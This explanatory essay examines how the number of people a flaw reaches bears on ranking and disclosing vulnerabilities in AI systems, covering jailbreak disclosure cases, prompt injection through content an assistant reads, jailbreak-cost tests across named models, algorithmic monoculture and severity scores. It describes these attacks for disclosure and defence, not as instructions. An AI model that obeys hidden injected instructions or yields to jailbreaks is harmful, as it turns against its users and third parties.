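# How the number of people exposed shapes the ranking and disclosure of vulnerabilities in AI systems

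## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and what is disclosure?

A vulnerability in an AI system is a weakness that someone can use to make the system break a security or safety policy. Disclosure means telling the company that runs the system, other companies whose systems may share the weakness, and at some point the public. Both ideas come from software security, where engineers have argued for more than thirty years over who should learn of a weakness and when. The question matters more for general-purpose AI because so many people use so few systems. A vulnerability's *exposure* is the number of people, products or machines it can reach, which for a leading chatbot is in the hundreds of millions.

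In November 2024, the researcher David Kuszmar found a way to make ChatGPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, give help that its safeguards should have refused. SC Media reported that he tried to tell OpenAI but could not get through. He then went to the FBI and to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, without result, according to a report by the news site BleepingComputer, reposted by Digitpatrox. BleepingComputer's journalists wrote to OpenAI on his behalf in December and got no answer either. They sent him to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors. CERT/CC finally reached OpenAI through its own reporting platform, and published its public notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), on 30 January.

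For those two months or more, Kuszmar had a working attack on a product that millions of people used. He could have posted it online, which would have forced OpenAI to notice but also given the method to anyone who wanted it. If he had dropped the matter, the weakness would have remained for others to find, and he couldn't know whether someone already had.

### The terms

CERT/CC's staff described what he found as a vulnerability, but it would not count as one under one of OpenAI's policies. That policy deals with CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the catalogue that gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number. The "exposures" in its name do not refer to how many people a weakness reaches. OpenAI limits the policy to technical weaknesses that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data, and sends reports about model behaviour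 to other channels. The limit follows the catalogue's definition of a vulnerability, which *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) quotes in full. Under that definition, a chatbot's helping a stranger write malware does not count as a vulnerability, because the chatbot has leaked nothing and is still running.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys AI reporting channels and proposes a shared one, uses a wider vocabulary. Its broadest term is *flaw*, which means any conditions or behaviour that let a system violate a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone is hurt. An *incident* is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. The paper defines both *hazard* and *vulnerability* as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident,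 and notes only that safety engineers tend to say *hazard* and security professionals *vulnerability*.

Hazards and vulnerabilities are both flaws, but in practice a vulnerability is a flaw that an adversary can exploit. If a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug, that is a hazard. If a patient takes the dose and falls ill, that is an incident. If someone can trick the same chatbot into revealing another patient's records, that is a vulnerability.

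### Four kinds of AI flaw

A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Most jailbreaks work on a narrow range of requests. A *universal jailbreak* works across many kinds of harmful request, and developers worry about these far more because a single discovery allows a wide range of misuse. The person using a jailbreak wants the forbidden answer, and any victims are usually outside the conversation.

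In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interest. The harm depends almost entirely on what the system can access. Cattell and colleagues point out that an injection may do little harm through a basic chatbot but a great deal through an assistant with access to a person's email and calendar. They report that Microsoft's bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within a stated scope) also judged prompt injections by what they reached, excluding those that did not reach other users' privileged information.

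Unusual or hostile inputs can also cause a model to make errors. An image classifier may mislabel a slightly altered picture, or a malware detector may miss a malicious file disguised as a harmless one. Security teams often rank altered images low because simple clean-up of the input defeats many of them and real attackers tend to have easier options. But when a security firm showed in 2019 that it could get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC issued a formal notice, though the case never received a CVE number.

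The last kind is harmful behaviour in ordinary use, when nobody is attacking the system. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, give bad mental health advice as one example; biased treatment of a group of users is another. Ordinary use can also reveal conventional security failures. In *URGENT*, published by Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for companies, a programming teacher describes using ChatGPT for everyday purposes and receiving detailed information that had not come from his account or his uploads. The bounty programme rated his report critical and paid him $2,000.

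### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordination

Attackers cannot use a flaw they don't know about. A fix takes time to write, and customers take longer still to install it, so publishing a flaw always gives attackers a head start on some customers. But secrecy prevents this only if nobody else finds the flaw. Security researchers call it *rediscovery* when someone else independently finds the same flaw, and when that is likely, secrecy benefits only the people who already know about it. Secrecy also leaves a vendor with little reason to spend money on a problem its customers cannot see.

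Organised handling of vulnerability reports began after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, knocked out thousands of machines on the early internet in November 1988. The US Defense Department's research agency responded by funding CERT/CC as a single centre to receive reports and issue warnings. CERT/CC worked privately with vendors and tended to publish once a fix existed. Some researchers came to think this let vendors leave reports unaddressed for as long as they liked.

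They turned to public mailing lists. Bugtraq started in 1993 and Full Disclosure in 2002, and on both, people posted details of vulnerabilities where vendors, defenders and attackers could read them at the same time. Advocates of immediate full disclosure argue that users have a right to know what they are running, that they can often protect themselves before a fix arrives (by switching a feature off, for instance), and that public embarrassment gets vendors to fix their software. The harm falls on users who cannot protect themselves and who learn of the flaw, if at all, after attackers do.

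Most of the industry settled on a compromise called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period in between, when those who know agree not to publish, is an *embargo*. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' products, set the best-known deadline in 2014. It would normally publish after 90 days, whether or not the vendor had a fix. A fixed deadline addresses the old complaint about CERT/CC's method, because vendors can no longer delay publication by doing nothing. Deadlines have since changed, and they vary between organisations.

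There is some evidence that pressure on vendors works. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis of software vendors which found that disclosure greatly sped up the release of patches. This counts against secrecy, but it does not settle whether coordinated disclosure is better than full disclosure, which puts even more pressure on vendors.

Researchers have applied the 90-day custom to AI. In 2023, a team led by researchers at Google found that ChatGPT would output passages of its training data under certain conditions. The team told OpenAI privately and published the finding 90 days later. Cattell and colleagues cite this as a model of cooperation.

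Other cases have gone less smoothly. In late 2023 the Zero Day Initiative (2023), which buys vulnerabilities from researchers and reports them to vendors, told one vendor about a way around its model's content policy. The vendor replied that its bounty did not cover this type of flaw and that it would pass the report to another team. Eight days later the programme published the case as a zero-day, meaning a vulnerability with no fix available. The only advice it could give users was to restrict their interaction with the application.

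Coordination also depends on finders being willing to report flaws. Terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and these bans, read broadly, cover most serious testing. Longpre and Appel therefore ask developers for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith testing. Without one, they argue, many researchers who find a flaw keep it to themselves.

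### Where the software model fits badly

Coordinated disclosure was developed for software vulnerabilities. Such a vulnerability usually sits in identifiable code, an engineer can reproduce it on demand, and a patch removes it. Cattell and colleagues gave an early and fairly complete account of how AI flaws differ.

Machine-learning models are expected to make mistakes. Users of a spam filter know that it will let some spam through, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, and even a report of thousands may only add a little to the training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way to get past the filter. But developers cannot accept some outputs even once. Deciding where a given behaviour falls between these two extremes takes judgement, and the question rarely comes up with conventional software.

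Chance also makes reports harder to check. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question once in every hundred tries on average, each try independent of the others. An engineer who repeats the question 20 times has a probability of 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the report. She needs about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports on model outputs to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts, which a single screenshot can't show.

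A model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters set during training, so engineers cannot trace a flaw to a faulty line of code. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining its purpose as remedies, all slower and less precise than a patch. The CVE catalogue works best when the flaw involves ordinary software around the model. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has received CVE numbers for weaknesses to prompt injection because the damage occurs through code that developers can correct.

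A fix for a vulnerability in an AI system can be partial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. After a government order over a reported jailbreak of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. These claims are compatible because a developer can block a known jailbreak and close variants of it without removing whatever made the model susceptible. Cattell and colleagues also warn that a problem solved in one version of a model may return in the next.

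One way to measure the degree is by how much an attacker has to spend. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by a nonprofit that Gleave runs. The testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 on xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost for those models above $14,200. These are FAR.AI's own figures, announced in a press release, and the attacks were deliberately basic, so a cleverer search might find one on those two models. Still, it seems better to ask how much a model's safeguards cost to break than whether they have been fixed.

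A flaw often affects more than one developer. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two methods that worked against several companies' products. The Hacker News (2025) listed ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI among them. When many software products contain the same faulty library, people can work out who needs a warning by checking which products use it. The AI products mostly run on separate models from rival firms, so there is no shared code to check for a *transferable flaw* (one that also works on other developers' models). Longpre and Appel say that such transfer is common and that finders often tell only one of the affected firms. Flaws do not always transfer, though. The FAR.AI testers ran the same kinds of attack on all four models and broke two.

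Keeping a record of a flaw is also harder. Most people use a *hosted model*, which runs on its developer's servers, so a single change reaches every user. This makes rep
airs easier to distribute, but users cannot see which version they are using, and after a change nobody outside the company can reproduce the original problem. With an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, outsiders can keep testing the flawed version indefinitely, but the developer cannot recall the copies.

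### Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's proposal

Cattell and colleagues respond with a procedure called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They define a flaw more narrowly than Longpre and colleagues do, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope, so the developer must first write down that intent and scope. The developer does this in an extended *model card*, the fact sheet that many developers already publish with a model. The intent section states what the system is for, with numbers where possible, such as a false-positive rate of 0.001 for a malware detector. The scope section lists the known problems that the developer has no intention or ability to resolve within the next year.

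A finder then submits a set of inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim and whether the behaviour violates the stated intent. It may reject a report on statistical grounds, such as unrepresentative examples. The finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data before it rules. Once the developer or the panel accepts a report, the developer adds the samples to its tests, and an automated check reruns them periodically in case the problem comes back.

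One objection is that the developer sets the standard for its own model, and a sparse model card leaves little to violate. Cattell and colleagues contrast the long card for Meta's Llama 2 with the sparse one for Mistral's base model. Their partial answer is a "common use" clause, which makes flaws in a use the card never mentioned reportable once enough people use the model that way. They leave the threshold open, as some percentage of users or some number of deployments. Exposure therefore helps determine whether a behaviour counts as a flaw, before anyone assesses how serious it is.

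A 2024 trial of the procedure at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, used model cards, a submission platform and an adjudicating panel. Longpre and colleagues think the event showed that structured outside testing is feasible at scale. Their verdict is not quite independent, because Avijit Ghosh is a lead author of both papers. Developers at a conference exercise have also already agreed to take part, so getting a company to accept the panel's ruling on a report it did not want would be a harder test.

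### Software bugs that AI tools find

News coverage often confuses flaws in AI systems with ordinary software bugs that people find by using AI. Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* describes a 2026 case in which researchers at the startup Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude while looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's systems under OpenAI's bug bounty. They got in through Discourse, the software behind OpenAI's community forum, and reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository. The vulnerabilities were in conventional software, although the case involved two AI companies. The researchers reported them and OpenAI fixed them, following the conventional process for software bugs.

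OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) likewise concerns bugs in other people's software, including those that OpenAI's AI agents discover. The location of the weakness determines how a report is sorted, regardless of who or what found it. AI-found bugs still affect the disclosure of flaws in AI systems, because a tool that easily finds bugs for a researcher can find the same bugs for an attacker. This makes rediscovery during an embargo more likely and is already changing the deadlines that AI researchers borrowed from software security.

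## Why does the number of users change how much a vulnerability matters?

A rough estimate of the harm from a vulnerability needs three numbers: how many people it can reach (N), the chance that it hits any one of them (p), and the average harm to a person it hits (h).

expected harm = N × p × h

Suppose a flaw in an email assistant gives each user a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 this year. If the assistant has 20,000 users, about two of them will lose money and the expected loss is $1,000. An engineer would describe the flaw the same way if the assistant had 200 million users, but about 20,000 of them would lose money and the expected loss would be $10 million.

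The other two factors count just as much. A flaw that reaches only 2,000 people, with a 1 in 100 chance of costing each of them $500,000, also has an expected loss of $10 million. So a large user base is a reason to rank a flaw higher, but it doesn't determine the ranking by itself.

The formula wrongly treats p as fixed while N grows. Most vulnerabilities do harm only if somebody decides to attack, and the number of users affects that decision.

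### When an attack pays

Criminals who want money have to earn more than they spend. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and turning it into a working attack. If that cost is c, and the attack succeeds on a share p of N users with a profit of v per victim, the attack is profitable only when N × p × v is greater than c.

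A hypothetical attack costs $100,000 to develop, works on 0.1 per cent of users and earns $10 from each victim. The break-even point is 100,000 ÷ (0.001 × 10), or 10 million users. Against a product with 1 million users, the attacker would earn $10,000 and lose $90,000 overall, so nobody motivated by money would develop the attack. Against a product with 50 million users, the attacker would earn $500,000, for a profit of $400,000.

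Suppose that each victim loses $200, since victims usually lose more than the thief gains. At 9 million users the harm is zero, because there is no attack, and at 11 million it is $2.2 million. The risk jumps at a threshold instead of rising in proportion to the number of users. In reality attackers have different skills and costs, so the risk would rise steeply rather than all at once, but doubling the number of users can still increase the risk by far more than double.

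In 2008 the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used game theory to estimate when criminals would turn from Windows to the Mac. According to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, he found that if antivirus software caught about 80 per cent of attacks on Windows, Macs would become attractive targets at around 16 per cent of the market. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If Macs have no protection and make up 16 of every hundred computers, attackers can reach all 16, compared with about 17 of the 84 Windows machines, where one attack in five gets through.

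Mass attacks on Macs came earlier than that. *Game Theory, Antivirus Improvements Explain Rise In Mac Malware*, a summary that a reader posted on the discussion site Slashdot, puts Apple's share at only 11 per cent when the Flashback trojan spread. O'Donnell's explanation was that he had probably underestimated Windows antivirus software. By the same arithmetic, an antivirus detection rate of 88 per cent would lower the threshold to 11 per cent. One case with a parameter adjusted afterwards is weak confirmation, but it suggests that attackers compare targets, so a product's risk depends on its rivals' defences as well as its own size.

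The threshold applies only to some attacks. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with mass phishing email. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each victim, so a larger population helps only if the attacker can pick out the people worth attacking. In Herley's example, an attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off, but only one person in 10,000 is a profitable target, so the attacker must find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among everyone else. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes the same point with pet names. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the accounts are worth.

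A large user base also brings some protection. Carlini and colleagues note that popular systems tend to have the best defences. Herley adds that an attack on millions of people is hard to miss, so it alerts defenders and attracts competing criminals. Both effects lower p as N rises, but they probably don't cancel the extra exposure, since criminals have continued to prefer popular targets.

Small products have been protected because nobody thought them worth attacking. Carlini and colleagues point out that an application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. They argue that language models are removing this protection by cutting the cost of finding simple flaws in obscure software. If c in the example above falls from $100,000 to $1,000, the threshold falls from 10 million users to 100,000, and the product with 1 million users becomes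 worth attacking.

Language models may also raise v, the profit per victim. Carlini and colleagues ran models over half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. One model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of what it flagged was correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and just under 70 per cent of what it flagged was correct. Running the models on the whole collection cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool, so the attack was not yet clearly good value in May 2025. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly, which lowers the threshold. A small user base still limits how many people a flaw can hurt, but it is becoming a poor reason to expect no one will attack.

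### Many failures at once

The calculations so far have treated victims separately, but a shared system can fail for all its users at once. Suppose 1,000 products each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. If they run on separate models that fail independently, about ten will fail, and the chance that more than 30 do is negligible. If they all run on one model and fail whenever it does, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will fail and a 1 per cent chance that all of them will.

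The expected number of failures is ten whether the systems fail separately or all at once, so the formula N × p × h gives both cases the same score. But simultaneous failures do more harm per person. If one hospital's scheduling system fails, other hospitals can take its patients, unless their systems fail the same morning. The formula treats h, the harm per person, as constant, although it rises with the number of people hit at once.

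Security experts argued over this when nearly everyone ran Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger to society. They said an attack can threaten a whole society either by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as the computer that handles emergency calls, or by spreading on its own from machine to machine. Defenders can closely guard a unique machine, but spreading attacks are harder to stop. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same weaknesses as the last. Spare computers protect well against random breakdowns but not against these attacks, because the spares have the same flaw. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the machines in a government or a critical industry.

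Schneier, one of the seven who signed that report, later listed three mistakes in its reasoning in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). First, computers that run the same software still differ in their settings, firewalls and updates, and the Storm worm infected only 1 to 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. Second, diversity is expensive, and one system that experts have locked down can be safer than two that less skilled staff look after. Third, two or three varieties give little protection, and they give more options to an intruder who needs only one way in. Dave Aucsmith had made the point about cost in his reply to Geer in *Monoculture*, arguing that an airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case one has a design fault.

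A column in Communications of the ACM disputed the assumption that different brands fail in different ways. Operating system developers borrow from one another, and programmers who work separately often overlook the same situations, so their programs fail on the same cases. This objection weakens the case for a cap on market share more than it weakens the original warning. If rival products share weaknesses, a cap does little good, and a flaw may expose more people than any one company has customers.

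General-purpose AI is in a similar situation to Windows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small number of models that underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and together affect billions of people. It warns that a fault in one model can spread to every application built on it. Products that call the same hosted model are more alike than two Windows machines were, because they all use the same copy. Schneier's first objection still partly applies, since each product adds its own instructions, filters and limits on what the model may do.

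Geer and colleagues also worried most about flaws that spread by themselves, which most known AI flaws don't do. Each person who wants to misuse a jailbreak has to apply it, and a prompt injection has to reach each victim through something the assistant reads. So although a shared flaw makes everyone vulnerable at once, it harms everyone at once only if something triggers it everywhere, such as a faulty update to the model.

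### Evidence on shared algorithms

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even when no one attacks it and it doesn't break down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a hiring market with two firms, each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or buy a ranking from an algorithm that makes fewer errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

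If two firms buy the same hiring algorithm, they get the same ranking of candidates. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, even if the ranking is wrong. If it had made its own ranking, it would have assessed the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by buying the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but the two would hire better people on average if both used their own judgement. A much more accurate algorithm would still beat human judgement, so the result shows that this loss can happen, but not how often. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that the risk to overall welfare there doesn't seem grave.

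An average can look fine while a few people do very badly. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the same people fail with every decision-maker, then divided that share by the share expected if failures were independent. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of applicants. If those errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.1 per cent of applicants. If the actual figure is 1 per cent, the ratio is 10.

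The first experiments used loan and census records to train models for different tasks, either on the same people's data or on separate samples from the same population. Sharing the data generally but not always made the models more likely to fail the same individuals. The models' error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

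The second set tested whether building on a shared model had the same effect, and the results were mixed. For images, models trained from scratch on the same small collection of photographs failed on the same people more often than models adapted from CLIP, a widely used image model. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they guess that CLIP's much broader training kept the adapted models from picking up the quirks of the small collection. For both images and text, the lightest form of adaptation, which leaves the shared model unchanged, produced more overlap in failures than retraining all of it. Two products built on one model may or may not share a flaw, depending on how each company adapted it, so both need to be tested.

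The models in those experiments were small by today's standards. Studies of large language models point fairly consistently towards shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are strongly correlated. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance, and warns that counting providers can therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is.

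*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining the answers of five programs by vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. People have long complained that separate programmers overlook the same cases, and this seems to be true of models as well.

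*Distillation*, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, may be one way weaknesses spread between models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that exploitable defects can pass unnoticed from a large model to every smaller one distilled from it, and reports growing evidence that groups of models share vulnerabilities.

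How much of this is excess agreement is open to dispute. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such claim needs a baseline for what independent models would do, and finds that the apparent monoculture can virtually disappear when the analyst chooses a different baseline. For example, when two models give the same wrong answer to a trick question, the match looks suspicious if every wrong answer was equally likely, but not if one of them was very tempting.

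The criticism matters much less for disclosure than for blaming the industry's lack of variety. Someone who has found a jailbreak needs to know whether it works on other companies' models. If it does, those companies' users are exposed, whether or not the overlap was statistically expected.

### Harm to users, harm by users and harm to everyone else

The number of users is most useful for judging how much a vulnerability matters when the users are the people harmed. Bad advice is the simplest case because it needs no attacker. Suppose 1 per cent of a chatbot's users ask about a medicine in a given week, and one answer in 10,000 is dangerously wrong. A chatbot with 500 million users would give 500 dangerous answers a week, while one with 50,000 users would give two or three a year, and the company that runs it may never notice the problem. Companies with more users therefore have more reason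 to fix rare flaws and a better chance of seeing them.

Data theft by prompt injection also grows with the number of users, but more steeply, because additional users make the attack more profitable. Writing hidden instructions on a web page takes the same effort whether a thousand assistants read the page or ten million, so the attack is scalable in Herley's sense. It becomes profitable when enough people with something worth stealing use assistants that will read the page.

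Misuse is different because the victims of a jailbreak are usually people other than the user, and the size of the user base is a poor guide to how many victims there will be. A better estimate multiplies the number of people with the intent, skill and access to cause harm by the chance that the model's help is decisive, and then by the damage that would result.

Suppose five people in the world could each use a particular jailbreak to cause a disaster, and it works on two models, one with 100 million users and one with 5,000. If anyone can open an account with either, all five people can reach both models, and the two flaws are equally dangerous. The relevant number is how many people *could* get access, which depends on who can sign up, what checks the developer makes and whether anyone can download the model.

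The profit threshold doesn't rule out attacks by people who want to cause deaths, because they don't need an attack to earn back its cost. Herley limits his argument to attackers who want money. Carlini and colleagues do the same, though they list curiosity, ideology, espionage and national security as other motives.

A model's help is less likely to determine whether an attack succeeds if the attacker can get similar help elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends heavily on the least secure frontier models available. If an equally capable model will answer the same question, fixing the popular one prevents little of this kind of harm. This doesn't hold when the popular model is also the most capable, because a less capable substitute may not be able to help.

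A product's popularity matters for casual misuse. Longpre and Appel name non-consensual intimate imagery among the harms that general-purpose AI already causes. A determined person will search for a tool that makes such images, but many people act on impulse and use whatever is already on their phone. So the number of offenders rises with the number of users, though the victims may never have used the product.

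People can also be harmed by a system that someone else uses on them. Bommasani and colleagues cite 700 companies, including more than 30 per cent of the Fortune 100 (the largest American firms by revenue), that relied on one vendor of hiring tools, HireVue. The users at those companies are recruiters, perhaps some thousands of them, but counting customers or users leaves out the job applicants, whom the tool's flaws can harm. If each company considers 2,000 applicants a year, the tool affects up to 1.4 million applications.

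Those people are also poorly placed to notice the problem. An applicant sees one rejection at a time and can't tell that the same software quirk caused them all. Each employer sees only its own results. When AI helps control a vehicle or a medical device, the person at risk may likewise be someone other than the user, such as a pedestrian or a patient.

### Measuring exposure

The easiest figure to find is the number of direct users. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the number is probably higher now. This figure overstates exposure when a flaw is in a feature that only some users have switched on. When the flaw is in the underlying model, the figure is too low, because other companies pay to build OpenAI's models into products used by people who have never opened ChatGPT. It also leaves out people whose job applications, medical notes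 or photographs someone else puts into the system.

Downstream products are harder to count. Longpre and Appel observe that companies often build general-purpose models into their services before the public knows about it, so nobody has a full list of who should receive a report. A developer that sells access to a hosted model knows its paying customers but may not know how many people each one serves.

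A downloadable model has no customer list. Bommasani and colleagues recorded 24 million downloads of the language model BERT in a single month of 2022. That figure indicates how widely BERT was used, but it can't be converted into a number of people, because one engineer's automated tests may download a model hundreds of times, while a single download may end up in a product with millions of users. Distilled models add to the uncertainty because they may contain the same flaw under another name.

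The number of users can greatly understate how many people a vulnerability in an AI agent could affect, because the agent acts on its users' behalf. For example, a chatbot with 50 million users and no access to their accounts has a thousand times as many users as a coding agent with 50,000. But if each of the agent's users lets it change software that serves 10,000 people, a successful prompt injection could affect up to 500 million people through the agent, compared with 50 million through the chatbot. The agent's total would be somewhat lower in practice because some people will use several of the affected programs.

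An agent's permissions affect both how much harm an attack can do and how many people it can reach. An assistant that can only read a mailbox can leak messages written by the mailbox's owner and by everyone who wrote to the owner. If it can also send messages, an attacker can use it to contact those same people under a name they trust, which comes closer to the self-spreading attacks that Geer and colleagues feared. An assistant that can spend money or delete files can do damage before anyone reads its output.

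It seems more useful to give rough estimates of the number of direct users, the number of people reached through downstream products, and what an affected agent can read, change or spend than to multiply them into a total that looks more exact than it is. An outside researcher can usually look up the number of direct users. The developer and its customers would have to work out the downstream number together. What an agent can do depends on settings that users and their employers chose, often one account at a time, and in many organisations nobody has written them down.

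## Do severity scores count the people exposed?

To decide what to fix first, most security teams start from a *severity score*, a number or band that ranks how serious a vulnerability is, rather than estimating exposure for every report. The common scores describe how damaging, easy or likely an attack is. Almost none counts the people an attack can reach, and neither do the scales that AI companies have drafted for jailbreaks.

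### How software scores treat exposure

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the most widely used severity scoring system, runs from 0 to 10 and is maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. An assessor works out the *base score* by answering a fixed set of questions about one vulnerable system, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attack needs a password or a click from the victim, and how badly the attack damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take over a server without logging in scores 9.8, whether 400 organisations run that server or 400,000.

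FIRST deliberately left exposure out. It wanted the base score to stay the same over time and across organisations, so that a vendor could publish it once and each customer could adjust it. This makes sense for a hospital deciding whether to patch a server, because the harm to its patients depends very little on how many other hospitals run the same program.

Version 2 of CVSS, from 2007, included an optional multiplier that resembled a measure of exposure. This multiplier, *target distribution*, reflected the share of an organisation's own systems that had the vulnerability. The assessor multiplied the score by 0 if no systems had it, by 0.25 if up to a quarter did, by 0.75 for 26 to 75 per cent, and by 1 above that. With no other adjustments, a flaw's score would fall from 10 to 2.5 in a company that ran the affected program on a tenth of its machines.

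The score still fell by three quarters if that tenth included the payroll server, and the calculation did not include the number of victims elsewhere. FIRST removed the multiplier in version 3, in 2015, and instead let organisations answer the base questions again for their own set-up. For example, a company can lower its score if it keeps the server off the internet.

Microsoft's DREAD scheme, from the early 2000s, considered the share of a product's users that a threat affected, rather than the number. A team rated each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then combined the ratings. Microsoft's 2003 guidance gave the top rating for affected users to a threat that reached all of a product's users in its default configuration, and the bottom rating to one that reached a very small percentage of them. A threat to a product with 400 users could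 therefore get the same rating as a threat to one with 400 million. Microsoft later gave up DREAD, which had a reputation for producing quite different numbers when different people rated the same threat.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, uses a decision tree instead of a score. An organisation that runs the affected software asks whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed its system is, whether attackers can automate the attack and what harm would follow. The answers lead to a decision, such as deferring the patch or installing it immediately. "Exposure" in SSVC means how easily an attacker can reach the system. A server on the open internet has the highest exposure even if only three people use it.

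The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the EPSS model uses more than 1,400 features, and that version 3 can give an organisation the same coverage of risk as a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the patching work. CISA keeps a separate list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Neither EPSS nor this list counts users, but both reflect popularity indirectly, because attackers prefer popular products. In the formula N × p × h, they are evidence about p, which partly depends on N.

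Suppose two file-sharing programs have the server flaw described above, and 400 organisations run one while 400,000 run the other. The EPSS figures in the table are invented. For the last row, suppose also that criminals have attacked only the more popular program so far.

| Scheme | 400 organisations | 400,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| CVSS 2, for a company with the program on a tenth of its machines | 2.5 | 2.5 |
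| DREAD rating for affected users | Top | Top |
| SSVC exposure | Open | Open |
| EPSS | 2% | 70% |
| CISA's list | Absent | Present |

A team that patches by CVSS base score would put both programs near the top of its list. A team that follows EPSS or CISA's list would fix the popular one first and might leave the other for months. That order is probably better for preventing this month's attacks. But EPSS is trained on past exploitation, and if language models are making obscure software worth attacking, a lack of past attacks on the less popular program is weaker evidence than it used to be that it will be left alone.

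Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is equivalent to choosing at random. It also reports that a CISA directive, BOD 26-04, replaced CVSS-based patching rules for US federal agencies with SSVC. The article's author has criticised reliance on CVSS for years, mainly because the base score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does for its owner. In his experience, most organisations never add that information.

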